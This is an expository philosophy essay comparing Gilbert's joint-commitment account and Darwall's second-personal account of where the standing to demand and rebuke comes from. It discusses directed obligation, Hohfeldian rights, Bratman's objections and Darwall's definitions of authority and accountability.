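# Standing to demand and rebuke in Gilbert's joint-commitment account and Darwall's second-personal account

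## What it means to have standing to demand or rebuke

In moral philosophy, standing is the authority to address a demand or a rebuke to someone. A creditor has standing to demand payment from a debtor, but a stranger who overhears them usually doesn't, even if the stranger knows all about the debt and is right that the debtor ought to pay. Margaret Gilbert and Stephen Darwall give two of the most developed accounts of where this authority comes from, and each starts from an everyday scene.

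In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) imagines José walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stopping before they get there. Marta can call him to account, ask for an explanation, insist that he start walking again, and rebuke him for stopping. José could do the same if Marta had stopped. Gilbert says only that it is not obvious that a bystander who saw exactly what Marta saw could do any of this.

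Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, uses the example of a man standing on a woman's foot to compare two ways she might give him a reason to move. One is to get him to see that she is in pain. If he feels for her, he will see her pain as a bad thing that there is reason to stop. Anyone who could relieve the pain has this reason, and he just happens to be very well placed to do so. She need not even speak to him, since he could see that she is in pain by noticing a whimper.

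She might instead demand that he move. To do this she has to address him, and the reason she gives him concerns him in particular, as someone doing what people can reasonably demand that others not do. He can sensibly accept this reason only if he accepts her authority to make the demand, which means also accepting that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal, meaning that its validity depends on someone's authority to address a claim or demand to the agent.

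Whether anyone has standing to demand an act is a separate question from how much the act matters. Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet and gives this rule more weight than any other consideration, but denies that he answers to anyone for following it, even God. Because he grants nobody a right to his forbearance, Darwall holds that he does not respect them as persons. The distinction is even clearer in logic. Reason requires people not to believe what contradicts the consequences of premises they know, but in general nobody has standing to demand consistency of anyone else. Two people who are trying to work something out together do have that standing, which Darwall attributes to their having taken on a common goal. Gilbert could accept this explanation almost unchanged.

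### Demands, requests, commands and threats

A robber who points a gun and says "Give me your money!" makes a demand in the everyday sense, but, as Gilbert (2015) remarks in *Joint Commitment*, the robber presumably has no standing to demand the money. The robber does give the victim a reason to hand it over. Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, takes the robber's order to be essentially a request backed by a threat, which succeeds, when it does, because of the balance of power. A victim who complies has recognised a danger but need not have recognised any authority. Darwall draws the same distinction for the law, where it is easier to miss because legal authorities also threaten people. A legal sanction purports to hold someone responsible for complying with a legitimate requirement, so respect for the law differs from a boxer's respect for an opponent's left jab.

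Requests and commands differ from demands in how they affect the addressee's obligations. De Kenessey (2017) draws the contrast in *Joint Practical Deliberation*. When someone asks a companion to gather kindling for the fire, nothing settles that the companion will do it until the companion says yes. A sergeant who orders soldiers to do fifty push-ups creates an obligation they did not have before. But someone who sees a man stamping on a child's sand castle and shouts "Stop that at once!" is insisting on something the man already has to do, which is what makes it a demand. De Kenessey himself thinks that demands and commands are a single speech act in different circumstances, a proposal about what the addressee will do that stands unless someone challenges it, but one can accept the contrast without accepting that theory.

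A request also involves some standing. In the interview *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) says that a speaker who makes a request, entreaty or reproach presupposes some authority to address the other person. A request differs from a demand in that the other person may refuse it without defaulting on anything.

Eskens (2024), in *Expressive Duties Are Demandable and Enforceable*, describes demanding as putting pressure on someone through a peremptory form of address that carries at least an implicit threat of blame. If the act was already due, the demand creates no new duty to perform it. Demanding also stops short of what Eskens calls enforcement, which covers physical force, deception and coercion. Someone who enforces a duty makes the alternatives more burdensome or harder to take, while someone who demands tries to steer the other person's deliberation.

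Nascimento (2025), in *On the normative impact of demanding, a hohfeldian interpretation*, agrees that a demand creates no new duty but argues that it does create a new reason. His central case is a person who owes something, has decided after deliberation not to do it, and has said so. If the demand gave that person nothing new to consider, they would have no reason to reopen the decision. Nascimento therefore argues that the demand must both prompt them to reconsider and count in favour of compliance when they do, though it may still not be decisive. He also takes from Gilbert's 2018 book *Rights and Demands* a distinction between asserting that one has a right and demanding what it is a right to. For example, a creditor might say "You do owe me that money, you know" simply to report the debt, with no intention of collecting it.

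### Having standing and being justified in using it

A person can have the standing to demand or rebuke without being justified, all things considered, in using it. Marta has the standing to sharply order José to start moving again. But as Gilbert points out, perhaps she should first ask whether anything is wrong, and help him if something is. If she snaps at him when a question would have been enough, she is being unkind, but she isn't claiming an authority she lacks. She also keeps her standing if she says nothing. Gilbert allows that people may decide not to enforce a right of this kind and still keep it.

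According to Eskens, a demand needs justifying because peremptory address is presumptively disrespectful to the person addressed. The speaker therefore needs standing and, at the least, good evidence that the other person will probably not do their duty. Nascimento makes a similar observation about a debtor who has decided to pay, where both parties know this and know that the other knows it. A demand from the creditor would be completely out of place, even though the debt still exists.

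Having standing to make a demand differs most from being justified in making it when people do wrong together. Suppose two burglars have agreed that one will keep watch while the other empties the safe (the example is not Gilbert's, but it fits what Gilbert says about wrongful joint acts). On Gilbert's view, each has standing to demand that the other do their part. Yet neither should make such a demand or give in to one. The idea that a burglar has authority over an accomplice is much easier to accept once one sees that it does not imply that the burglary is permissible or that anyone morally ought to go through with it.

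A person can also be justified in telling someone to do something without having the standing to demand it. If a roof tile is about to fall on José, a passer-by has an excellent reason to shout "Keep walking!" at him, but is not holding him to his walk with Marta. Darwall, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, likewise insists that even justified coercion is not in itself an exercise of authority. The difference between justification and standing matters for interpreting intuitions about cases, because the thought "she really shouldn't have said that" may mean that the speaker had no standing, or only that she had it and used it badly, and the two are easy to confuse.

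### Obligations to someone and obligations to do something

A promise is the clearest example of owing something to a particular person. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) lists what the recipient of a promise can do that third parties cannot. She can insist that the promiser keep it, or she can release him from it. If he breaks it, she can claim an apology and decide whether to forgive him. Darwall calls such an obligation bipolar because it runs between two poles, the person who owes the act and the person to whom it is owed. The more common term is directed obligation.

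An undirected obligation, which Darwall calls "moral obligation period" and Gilbert calls "plain duty", is an obligation to do something, considered apart from anyone to whom one might owe it. Darwall suggests that the obligation not to destroy beauty wantonly may be an example, and perhaps the obligation not to foul the environment. His distinction does not depend on these examples, because even if every actual obligation were owed to someone, "he did wrong" and "he wronged her" would still be different thoughts. A similar distinction appears in law, where in most cases only the injured party may decide whether to bring a civil suit for damages, while the public and its representatives decide whether to prosecute a crime, whatever the victim would prefer.

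The wording of an obligation is a poor guide to whether it is directed. Some moral and religious systems hold that the rich have a duty to be charitable "to the poor", which sounds directed. But Nascimento doubts that many believers in this duty would say that the poor can demand charity as a creditor can demand payment. The poor can only beg or exhort. He concludes that the duty is undirected and that the poor are its beneficiaries. He tests whether a duty is directed by asking whether the person it seems to be owed to can demand performance, which is close to Gilbert's way of thinking.

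De Kenessey sorts examples by who may demand what. Nobody can demand that he brush his teeth or keep up his painting, though he ought to do both. His mother can demand a call on her birthday, and his students can demand fair grading. It seems that anyone can demand that he not pour poison into the ocean. Any account of standing has to address this last group, where the speaker has no special tie to the offender. Darwall can accommodate it because he recognises two kinds of authority. Individual authority belongs to the wronged party, who may choose whether to use it. Representative authority belongs to everyone as a member of the moral community, and through it anyone may hold people to their undirected moral obligations. The person with the sore foot can therefore make a demand as the wronged party, as a representative of the moral community, or as both.

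The link between directed obligations and rights goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who complained in 1913 that lawyers used "right" for almost anything. He proposed to fix its meaning through "duty". In the passage that *Hohfeld on Rights* reproduces, X has a right against Y that Y stay off X's land, and the "correlative (and equivalent)" is that Y has a duty toward X to stay off it. The right and the duty are one relation, described from X's side or from Y's. The legal scholar Max Radin, as Nascimento reports, objected that even "correlative" wrongly suggests two things that go together, because if B must pay A a hundred dollars, B's duty is the same thing as A's right.

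Gilbert extends the equivalence to standing. In the relevant sense, the statements that Marta has a right against José to his walking on, that he owes it to her, and that he has an obligation to her not to stop all mean that she has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he stops. Gilbert thinks the talk of standing is the clearest of these descriptions, because "right" and "owe" have so many other uses. She calls a right in this sense a demand-right. Nascimento agrees that the duty and the entitlement to demand always come together, but he thinks that stating one does not mean the same as stating the other.

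The equivalence leaves open what the relation consists in. In *Rights and Demands*, a reply to the philosopher Frances Kamm, Gilbert (2025) argues that most theorists of rights go wrong by taking for granted that a duty to someone is a plain duty with an extra ingredient. They then argue about whether that ingredient is, for example, that the duty serves the right-holder's interests or that the right-holder has the power to waive it. Gilbert calls this the "duty-plus" assumption and sees no reason to grant it. Her directed obligation contains no plain duty, which is why the burglars can have obligations to each other without any moral duty. Darwall holds that anyone who violates a directed moral obligation also does wrong, other things being equal. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Darwall is speaking only of moral obligations and agrees that custom, law and even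 games can have the same two-ended structure without being morally binding. But they still disagree about whether standing is a moral matter to begin with.

### Rebuke, complaint and blame

A rebuke is the counterpart of a demand, and it calls someone to account after they have failed to do what they owed. Gilbert closes the reply to Kamm by setting aside complaining and blaming as different phenomena, which interest moral philosophers but which her theory of demand-rights is not meant to explain. People can blame a dead tyrant, or blame a colleague for years without telling anybody, and they can complain about José to a friend. A rebuke has to be addressed to José, and it requires authority over him. A bystander who watches him abandon Marta and thinks the worse of him is therefore not a counterexample to Gilbert's theory, whatever standing the bystander turns out to have.

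Darwall ties blame to standing much more closely than Gilbert does. He places complaint among the prerogatives of the wronged party, alongside seeking an apology and forgiving. He treats blame as a reactive attitude, P. F. Strawson's term for attitudes such as resentment, indignation and guilt, through which people hold one another to demands. The victim's resentment presupposes her individual authority. An onlooker's blame is impersonal, but on Darwall's reading of Strawson it still implicitly addresses a demand to the wrongdoer, so it presupposes representative authority. On this view, a bystander who silently blames José for some wrong has already claimed a standing in relation to him, whereas on Gilbert's view, which keeps blame separate, the bystander has not. Much of their disagreement about third parties starts from this difference over what counts as an exercise of standing.

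Gilbert calls the question of what gives a person this standing the demand-right problem, and she argues that the leading theories of rights do not solve it. Each either allows that someone could have a right without the standing to demand what it is a right to, or presupposes the standing without explaining how the person came by it. Kamm accepts that her own theory allows for rights without this standing, but in her review, *A Note on Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands* (Kamm 2021), she raises a concern about how Gilbert relates demand-rights to directed duties. Gilbert's own answer is that people gain standing through a joint commitment, which they create together and which, by default, none of them can cancel alone. Darwall holds that free and rational persons already have it because they are accountable to one another as equals.

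## How Gilbert derives standing from joint commitment

A commitment, in Gilbert's sense, is a constraint on what someone ought to do that comes from their own actions or states of mind. The simplest kind comes from a decision. Gilbert describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, later absent-mindedly walks the other way, and criticises herself when she notices. Gilbert thinks the criticism is correct. Sophia hadn't changed her mind, so walking elsewhere was an error, even if she chose the cafe on a whim and had no other reason to go there.

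Gilbert models joint commitment on this case, with two or more people in Sophia's place. They impose the commitment together, and it binds them jointly. Sophia's decision gave nobody else any authority over her lunch, so to derive standing, Gilbert has to show that people who bind themselves jointly also gain authority over one another.

### How people become jointly committed

In what Gilbert calls the basic case, each would-be party openly expresses personal readiness for the joint commitment to be in place, under common knowledge. Roughly, as Seumas Miller puts it in a review of Gilbert's essay collection *Joint Commitment: How We Make the Social World*, two people have common knowledge of something when each truly believes it, each truly believes that the other believes it, and so on. Suppose Bob overhears Lily telling a friend that she would love to dance with him, and Lily overhears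 Bob saying the same about her, but neither realises that the other was listening. Each knows that the other is willing, yet they are not jointly committed to anything. They become jointly committed if Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's".

Gilbert holds that these expressions are necessary and sufficient. An agreement is one way of making them, but people can become jointly committed without one. In non-basic cases, an earlier joint commitment allows one party to create new ones for both, as when Jane tells Tom to decide where they will go and he says "Okay!" Moral pressure alone does not create a joint commitment. If two people can rescue a drowning swimmer only by working out a plan together, morality may well require them to do so, but they are not jointly committed until they have bound themselves by their own wills. Coercion, however, need not prevent a joint commitment.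 According to Roth's *Interpersonal Obligation in Joint Action* (2018), Gilbert argues that even someone forced into acting with another person can have the resulting obligation.

Bob does not commit himself to dancing on condition that Lily does the same. Some readers, including Roth, took Gilbert's early work that way, and Roth explains that the theory would then fail, because each person would remain in sole charge of their own commitment, even if it depended on the other's, and so neither would owe the other anything. Bob and Lily's act of committing themselves also cannot be a joint action in the full sense. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, point out that Gilbert explains shared intention by joint commitment, so her account would be circular if creating a joint commitment already required a shared intention. The act of committing themselves must therefore consist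 of two individual acts, Bob's and Lily's.

This raises the question of how two individual acts add up to one commitment. Miller observes that telling someone you are ready to commit yourself to doing something informs them of your readiness but doesn't yet commit you. Roth has the same worry and suggests a reply on Gilbert's behalf. Perhaps certain obligations simply hold once people have expressed their readiness, as they do once someone has promised, and being jointly committed just consists in having those obligations. This reply removes any suspicion of a group mind. But Gilbert wants joint commitment to explain the obligations, which it can't do if it consists in having them.

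Smith (2015) gives a better reply in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, comparing being jointly committed with having promised. Someone is in the state of having promised because of a past act that nobody has since cancelled or fulfilled, and philosophers don't demand to know what that state consists of. The comparison seems right about what kind of thing a joint commitment is, but it doesn't explain why expressing readiness should create one.

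### What the parties are bound to do

Once Marta and José are jointly committed to walking to the bank, they, taken together, ought to walk there. Gilbert calls this an exclusionary constraint, meaning that their inclinations and desires cannot by themselves change what they ought to do. José has therefore gone wrong if he stops because he is bored. An emergency may justify stopping, although the commitment still stands. In Sophia's case, Gilbert suggests calling this non-moral "ought" the rational ought, and she leaves open whether morality also requires people to keep their joint commitments.

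People jointly commit themselves to doing something "as a body", where "doing" includes having a goal or a belief. Having a goal or belief as a body means acting and speaking, in the relevant ways, as a single holder of it would. Gilbert imagines Betty and Joe, who are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, she must not look amazed, whatever she privately thinks. Private goals can also differ from the collective one. Marta may plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José may plan to complain about his knee, each hoping to end the walk, but getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

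Sophia can end her personal commitment by changing her mind, but José needs Marta's agreement to end their joint one. If he announces "I'm going back home", Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert treats this requirement as a default that people can set aside. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they understand that they will walk together only for as long as it suits them both, Patty can stop whenever she likes.

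Roth thinks there are too many such exceptions. Guests at a reception drift from one conversation to another without asking anyone's permission. Friends who used to have lunch every month gradually stop, and nobody has released anybody. In sex, it is essential that either person can stop at any time. Gilbert can explain these cases by appeal to background understandings, but Roth sees a dilemma. If people can waive the need for agreement and still be acting together, that need was never essential to acting together. If they are not acting together in these cases, Gilbert has to explain why they seem to be. Roth suggests that perhaps people may withdraw on their own if they judge they have good reason, though they might still owe their partners a warning, an apology or an explanation, and maybe compensation.

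The dilemma weakens the derivation of standing less than it weakens Gilbert's theory of joint action. Two people can surely create a constraint together and also agree that either may lift it. But her explanation of Marta's standing becomes more conditional. It now depends on what Marta and José took for granted when they set out whether she can demand that he carry on or can only complain about how he behaves while he is still walking.

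### From being bound to being bound to each other

Gilbert insists that being subject to a constraint is one thing and being obligated to one another is another. To connect them she relies on her equivalence between standing, rights and directed obligations. Marta's standing to demand that José go on walking, her standing to rebuke him if he doesn't, his obligation to her not to stop, his owing it to her to go on and her right against him that he go on are five descriptions of a single relation, so Gilbert needs to establish only one of them. She sets aside institutions, where something like the standing to demand may come apart from something like the standing to rebuke. She then argues for Marta's standing to demand, and the argument can be set out like this:

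1. Marta and José have each openly expressed readiness to be jointly committed to walking to the bank, and this is common knowledge between them.
2. People who have done this are jointly committed, so José ought to go on walking, all else being equal, whatever he feels like doing.
3. Marta and José imposed this constraint together, so Marta is one of its authors.
4. To demand an act with standing is to demand it as, in a particular sense, one's own.
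5. In that sense, an act that a joint commitment requires belongs to the authors of the commitment.
6. So Marta has standing to demand that José go on walking, and José owes it to her.

Premise 4 comes from Joel Feinberg, and Gilbert admits that it is not very helpful on its own. She makes use of it by tying ownership to authorship. Marta helped to determine how José ought to behave, so she is in a position to call him to order and to rebuke him. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 161* illustrates Gilbert's idea that each party is answerable to all the others with the example of a group that has adopted a common line. If a member speaks in public as though there were no such line, the rest can call that member to account. They are objecting to conduct that is incompatible with a position they all adopted, not to a private disagreement.

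Gilbert starts from the judgement that any party to a joint commitment has the standing to demand conformity, which she thinks is intuitively true, and then uses co-authorship to explain it. She does not offer premises 3 to 5 as a proof. In *Rights and Demands* (2018), she describes the argument as "an intuitive judgement, plus an explanation of that judgement" (quoted in Gopal Sreenivasan's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The argument therefore gives readers who don't share the intuition little reason to change their minds.

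The intuition has some merit, though. In Gilbert's example, Anna tells Marco, "Don't walk away!" If Marco asks what business it is of hers, Anna can answer that she joined him in committing them both to wait until Roberta arrived. This is a good answer that a passing stranger couldn't give.

Premise 5 is harder to accept, because giving someone a reason to act does not generally make the act yours to demand. A man who floods a road gives every driver a reason to turn back, but he has no authority to insist that they do. Gilbert would reply that the man did not impose a constraint by an act of will, and that the drivers had no part in it. Sophia is a better test, because she did impose a constraint on herself by an act of will. If authors own the acts that their commitments require, Sophia owns the act of having lunch at Cafe Rosso and can rebuke herself for missing it. Smith reads Gilbert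 as accepting this. On this reading, whoever creates a commitment, alone or with others, owes it to themselves to fulfil it, so people who create one together owe it to each other.

Miller thinks Sophia's sort of mistake involves no right or obligation. Someone who forgets a decision has failed at something, but only in the way that a plan or a judgement can fail. If Miller is correct, two people in Sophia's position could each make a mistake without owing the other anything. Much of Gilbert's derivation therefore depends on whether Sophia is rebuking herself or is merely annoyed when she puts her hand to her brow.

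Roth raises two further problems about ownership. Owners can usually transfer what they own, so Marta could apparently hand over her claim on José's walking to a bystander, who could then demand that he walk. Gilbert might reply that this kind of ownership isn't transferable. Roth thinks Gilbert would then need a moral rule or some larger social institution to explain why, and she wants her account to do without either. A simpler answer may be that nobody can transfer having made something, so if owning the act just means having co-authored the constraint, Marta has nothing to hand over. But "own" then adds nothing to "co-author", and premise 5 comes close to asserting what Gilbert set out to explain.

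Roth also asks to whom José owes his walking. He and Marta created the commitment together, so he seems to owe it to the pair. In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), which Roth quotes, Gilbert answers that any one of the creators can make the demand in the name of them all. So when Marta demands that José walk on, she does so as co-creator of the commitment and not in her own name. This answer suits the group with a common line very well, but it suits a broken promise less well, because the person who was let down normally complains on her own behalf.

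### Hume's doubt about willing an obligation

Premise 2 assumes that people can obligate themselves by an act of will. David Hume denied this in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, writing that it is impossible "that we could ever will a new obligation". As Salice and Massin recount, Gilbert calls Hume's claim the "No Willing" dogma and rejects it for two reasons. It takes two wills to create a joint commitment, and the obligation they create is not a moral one. Sreenivasan grants that there are non-moral obligations of this kind, but would have liked Gilbert to explain what difference their being non-moral makes and why that is enough to answer Hume.

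Hume's argument suggests part of an explanation. He held that we have a moral obligation to do something when its neglect displeases us in a certain way. To create a new obligation, we would therefore have to create a new sentiment, and we can't do that by deciding to. This argument doesn't apply to an "ought" that does not depend on moral sentiment. But even if we reject Hume's theory of morals, it is puzzling that people could become bound, by any sort of "ought", just by expressing their willingness to be bound.

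The example of Sophia helps more with this puzzle than the word "non-moral" does. For Gilbert, it is already a fact that decisions give people reasons, so Sophia doesn't have to make it true and only has to decide. Presumably the principle that joint commitments bind also holds already, and Marta and José only do what brings them under it. This is a respectable answer to Hume, but a moral theorist could give it too, by saying that morality already requires people to keep their promises and that anyone who promises comes under the requirement. Calling the "ought" non-moral lets Gilbert say that it can hold even between people who have agreed to do something wicked.

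The number of wills matters for a different reason. Sophia can end her commitment by changing her mind, but José can't. The natural explanation is that lifting a constraint takes everyone who imposed it, which is one person in Sophia's case and two in José's. Anyone who accepts that decisions bind has little reason to resist this, but not everyone accepts that they do. Salice and Massin note that if Laura decides to kill Sam then, in Gilbert's terms, she has a sufficient reason to kill him. This is uncomfortable, though less so than it sounds, because her moral reasons not to kill him still count against it. A sceptic will still say that neither Laura's decision nor Sophia's whim created any reason at all.

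### Acting together without joint commitment

Some philosophers think they can explain what Marta and José are doing without joint commitment. The best-known alternative, Michael Bratman's, uses only the intentions of individuals, and none of its conditions is an obligation. On his account, Marta and José each intend that they walk to the bank, and that they do so through the other's intention as well as their own. Their plans mesh, they respond to each other along the way, each intention persists only as long as the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

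Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, accepts that people who act together normally owe each other something. He holds that our everyday idea of acting together combines an understanding of what it is with an understanding of what the participants owe each other. He thinks Gilbert is wrong to build these obligations into the activity, because they need support from a separate norm that philosophers have to state and defend. A likely candidate is the norm that people shouldn't let down those they have led to rely on them.

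Gilbert has two replies to explanations of this kind. First, people who make an agreement usually come to rely on each other, but reliance is not part of the agreement, and she thinks the parties have their rights whether or not they rely on each other. Second, she doubts that a moral requirement not to disappoint Marta would give Marta the standing to demand anything. The second reply is stronger. José plausibly has a moral obligation to carry on because Marta is counting on him, but it takes a further step to show that she may therefore order him to, and Bratman has said only that a norm of this sort needs defending.

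Gilbert and Bratman disagree most sharply about insincere agreements. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but each secretly intends to give up on the way. Gilbert says they have a collective goal. Bratman answers that neither intends that they get to the bank, so their intentions would explain the walk's failure but couldn't explain its success. He can grant that each may criticise the other for breaking the agreement. Smith counts such cases in Gilbert's favour, because people often sign up for a plan they disapprove of and hope will fail. But if Bratman and Gilbert both allow that Marta may complain, we can't use the example to choose between their explanations of her standing.

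In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, also from 2022, Gilbert answers Bratman with a story about a customer called Dee, who wants to buy human-like creatures that can carry a table up her steps and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers creatures whose intentions depend on one another, but each creature controls its own intentions, so any of them might change its mind and leave. The firm could add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee the results, since a creature that took up Ayn Rand's ideas might conclude that it was free to quit whenever it liked. Dee buys from the Gilbert firm, whose creatures understand that they can't cancel a joint commitment alone and that the others may rebuke them if they break it.

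Dee's choice is sensible, and it shows why people would want standing over their partners. But it does not show that they get this standing by co-authoring a constraint, because people who wrongly believed they owed each other help would carry the table just as reliably.

Miller tries to do without obligation altogether. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent locked rooms who cannot communicate. Each would like some chocolate, and a machine in the wall will give them a bar each if they both insert a key within five minutes. All of this is common knowledge. When they insert their keys, Miller regards this as a joint action, though neither has made a commitment to the other. If a fly had distracted John and he had missed his chance, Mary would have been irritated, but he would have broken no obligation to her.

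Gilbert could well deny that John and Mary act together in her sense. As Smith observes, she and Bratman both set out to explain partnership, in which people treat each other as more than part of the circumstances. The example even supports her account a little, since Mary has no standing to rebuke John, apparently because there has been no exchange between them. But anyone who traces standing to the assurances people give each other would expect the same result.

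### Whether joint commitment is the only source

Besides claiming that joint commitment is one source of standing, Gilbert tentatively proposes the joint-commitment conjecture, which is that all demand-rights rest on joint commitments. She says only that joint commitment "may well be the only ground", and Watson (2023), in *Chloe and Fern, Cam and Donna*, collects similar hedges from Gilbert's book, such as that it is "at least not clear" that there are demand-rights anywhere else. On Watson's reconstruction, the reasoning is that a demand-right must have a ground, since it cannot just "be there", and joint commitment is the only convincing ground anyone has found, so it is reasonable to suppose that there is no other.

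Gilbert's argument depends on ruling out the alternatives, and Sreenivasan thinks that she dismisses one of them too quickly. This is Joseph Raz's view that people have a right when their interests are important enough to justify placing someone else under a duty. Sreenivasan argues that if my interests can justify imposing a duty on you, they can also justify my standing to demand that you perform it, which should be easier. Gilbert could answer that a good case for giving someone authority doesn't yet give it to them, just as the best candidate for a job doesn't hold it until someone appoints her. That seems correct, but the co-authorship argument must then also show that the parties actually have authority, not just that there is a good case for giving it to them. Property is another difficulty for Gilbert's conjecture, because owners seem able to demand that complete strangers keep off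 their land.

Gilbert's account has trouble even with promises, which should be an easy case. She holds that when Laura promises to call Sam, the two of them jointly commit themselves to endorsing the plan that Laura call him. This explains why Laura may rebuke Sam if he accepts her promise and then takes his phone off the hook. But if they made the commitment together, it seems that Sam can't cancel it alone, and most people think the recipient of a promise can.

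Gilbert questions whether recipients can always release someone from a promise. Salice and Massin discuss her example of Joe, who has promised to return Jane's book on Tuesday. Jane tells him that he can keep it, and Joe replies that he promised to return it and will. Gilbert finds it unclear whether Jane can insist that the promise is over. Salice and Massin think that she plainly can. She can't forbid Joe to bring the book back, but she can release him from owing it to her under the promise. Gilbert's fallback is that promises may come with an understanding that they last only as long as the recipient wishes. Salice and Massin object, more convincingly, that Sam could release Laura even if neither of them had ever thought about the matter.

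They also doubt that people think of promises as joint. If someone asked Sam whether he and Laura had jointly committed to her calling him, he would probably say that the commitment was hers. In *Social Norms and Obligation*, Stahl (2024) reports a similar complaint by Valentini about social norms. If Valentini jumped a queue and someone told her that she was violating their joint commitment, she wouldn't know what commitment they meant.

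Gilbert has a reasonable answer to this. She wants to describe what she calls the deep structure of people's thought, and she expects that everyday language may have no word for it. The evidence should then come from whom people treat as entitled to complain, and Stahl offers some support. In a family whose members all call each other on their birthdays, someone forgets to call. The person whose birthday it was can complain, and Stahl thinks everyone else in the family can too, because it was "our norm". Their special standing is hard to explain if the norm is only a belief and an intention that each member happens to have.

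A more radical challenge comes from Adolf Reinach, a German philosopher who wrote about promises in 1913 and whose views Salice and Massin defend. Like Gilbert, he held that promises always create obligations, that these are owed to the recipient, and that they are not moral. But he thought there was nothing further to explain, because promising is a basic kind of act that by its nature creates a claim and an obligation. If he is right, joint commitment is not what gives the recipient of a promise her standing, and the conjecture is false. Gilbert can fairly say that an explanation is better than none. But her own explanation also stops, at the claim that decisions and joint commitments bind the people who make them.

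Watson doubts that joint commitments are the only source of demand-rights, and also that they always create them. He is most struck that, if they were the only source, there would be no moral demand-rights, and nobody would have the standing to demand anything of anyone simply as one person to another. This would follow because Gilbert holds that people create joint commitments by willing them but cannot will moral obligations and rights into existence.

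## How Darwall derives standing from mutual accountability

Darwall starts from cases like that of a train passenger who demands that a stranger get off her foot. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) and later papers, he argues that people can make such demands simply as persons, because persons are accountable to one another. The passenger's standing would be hard to explain if people gained standing only through joint commitments, since she and the stranger have committed themselves to nothing together.

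The book responds to a challenge that Elizabeth Anscombe set moral philosophers in 1958, which Stern recounts in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics* (2014). Anscombe thought moral obligations resemble laws, and that laws need someone with the authority to make them. God could fill this role, but many people no longer believe in God, and she thought nothing else could fill it. She dismissed as absurd Kant's idea that people legislate for themselves. Societies enforce norms, but some have enforced the persecution of Jews and many failed to forbid slavery. Darwall agrees that obligation requires an authority, but he thinks everyone has it. He bases obligation on what people could legitimately demand, whether or not they do, so slave owners had an obligation not to keep slaves even where nobody told them so.

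### Four ideas that define one another

Darwall defines each of four ideas by means of the others:

- **Authority.** One person has practical authority over another if the other has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and is accountable to her for complying.
- **Accountability.** One person is accountable to another if the other has the authority to make some valid demand of him, which gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
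- **Legitimate claim or demand.** A claim is legitimate if it falls within the authority of the person who makes it, so that the addressee has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to her for doing so.
- **Second-personal reason.** A reason is second-personal if it consists in, or derives from, a legitimate claim that the agent is accountable for meeting.

If soldiers accept that their sergeant's order to fall in gives them a new reason to fall in, they must also accept that her demand is legitimate, that she has authority over them, and that they are accountable to her if they disobey.

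The circularity in Darwall's definitions is not in itself a defect, since buying can't be explained without mentioning selling either. But the definitions don't establish that anyone has authority, just as understanding how buying and selling are related doesn't establish that anyone has ever sold anything. The definitions apply just as well to a code of duelling as to morality.

Gilbert's five descriptions of Marta's relation to José also explain one another, but Gilbert thinks joint commitment shows how people come to stand in that relation. Darwall says of his own four ideas that "there is no way to break into this circle from outside it" (quoted in Schaab, *Moral Obligation*, 2022). Premises that contain none of the four cannot entail a conclusion that contains one. In particular, showing how good it would be if a person had authority does not show that she has it.

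Darwall uses this point against Joseph Raz, who holds that the normal way to justify someone's authority over you is to show that you would do better, by your own reasons, if you followed their directives. Stern reports Darwall's counterexample of an expert in Chinese cooking. You may well cook a better dinner by doing everything the expert tells you, but the expert can't insist that you do it, and you don't have to answer to the expert if you ignore the advice and spoil the meal.

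### From wrongness to authority

Darwall's argument that moral obligation belongs in this circle has five steps:

1. An act is morally wrong if and only if the agent would deserve blame for doing it without an excuse.
2. Blame is a reactive attitude, like resentment, indignation and guilt.
3. Anyone who has one of these attitudes towards a person implicitly addresses a demand to that person.
4. Anyone who addresses a demand presupposes the authority to make it, and also presupposes that the addressee can recognise this authority and act on it.
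5. So anyone who thinks an act wrong must suppose that people have the authority to demand that others not do it, and that those others can comply because the demand is legitimate.

Darwall takes step 1 from John Stuart Mill and some more recent philosophers, and regards it as a truth about the concept of wrongness. Mill observed that we would like people to do certain things, and may even despise them for not doing so, while admitting that they aren't bound to. Someone who thinks that morality strongly recommends giving a kidney to a stranger, but doesn't require it, may be mistaken but isn't confused. So "obligatory" can't just mean "what there is most moral reason to do". According to Darwall, it means that failing to do the act would deserve blame, unless the agent had an excuse. The exception is needed because someone with a good excuse may have done wrong without deserving blame.

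Darwall's account also explains why an obligation seems to settle what to do, rather than being one more consideration to weigh. He argues that it makes no sense to blame someone for an act while accepting that they had sufficient reason to do it. If an act is wrong only when doing it without an excuse would deserve blame, then calling it wrong implies that the agent had conclusive reason not to do it.

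Darwall's account is hard to combine with the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. In an interview with Marshall, he says that anyone who holds this view must also think that people deserve blame, unless they have an excuse, whenever they do anything less good. Most consequentialists are reluctant to say this, and might reply that we should blame people only when blaming them does some good. Darwall's answer relies on P. F. Strawson, who argued that the benefits of holding people responsible are the wrong sort of reason for doing so. For example, blaming an innocent man might calm an angry crowd, but he still wouldn't deserve the blame.

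Steps 2 and 3 also come from Strawson, who distinguished reactive attitudes from "objective" ones such as disgust and annoyance. You can be disgusted by a man without wanting anything from him, but resenting him involves holding him to a demand. Strawson wrote that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes". Darwall says these attitudes come with an implicit RSVP. He contrasts them with vengeance, which aims only to get even. Following Adam Smith, he thinks someone who resents an injury mainly wants the offender to realise that the injury was undeserved.

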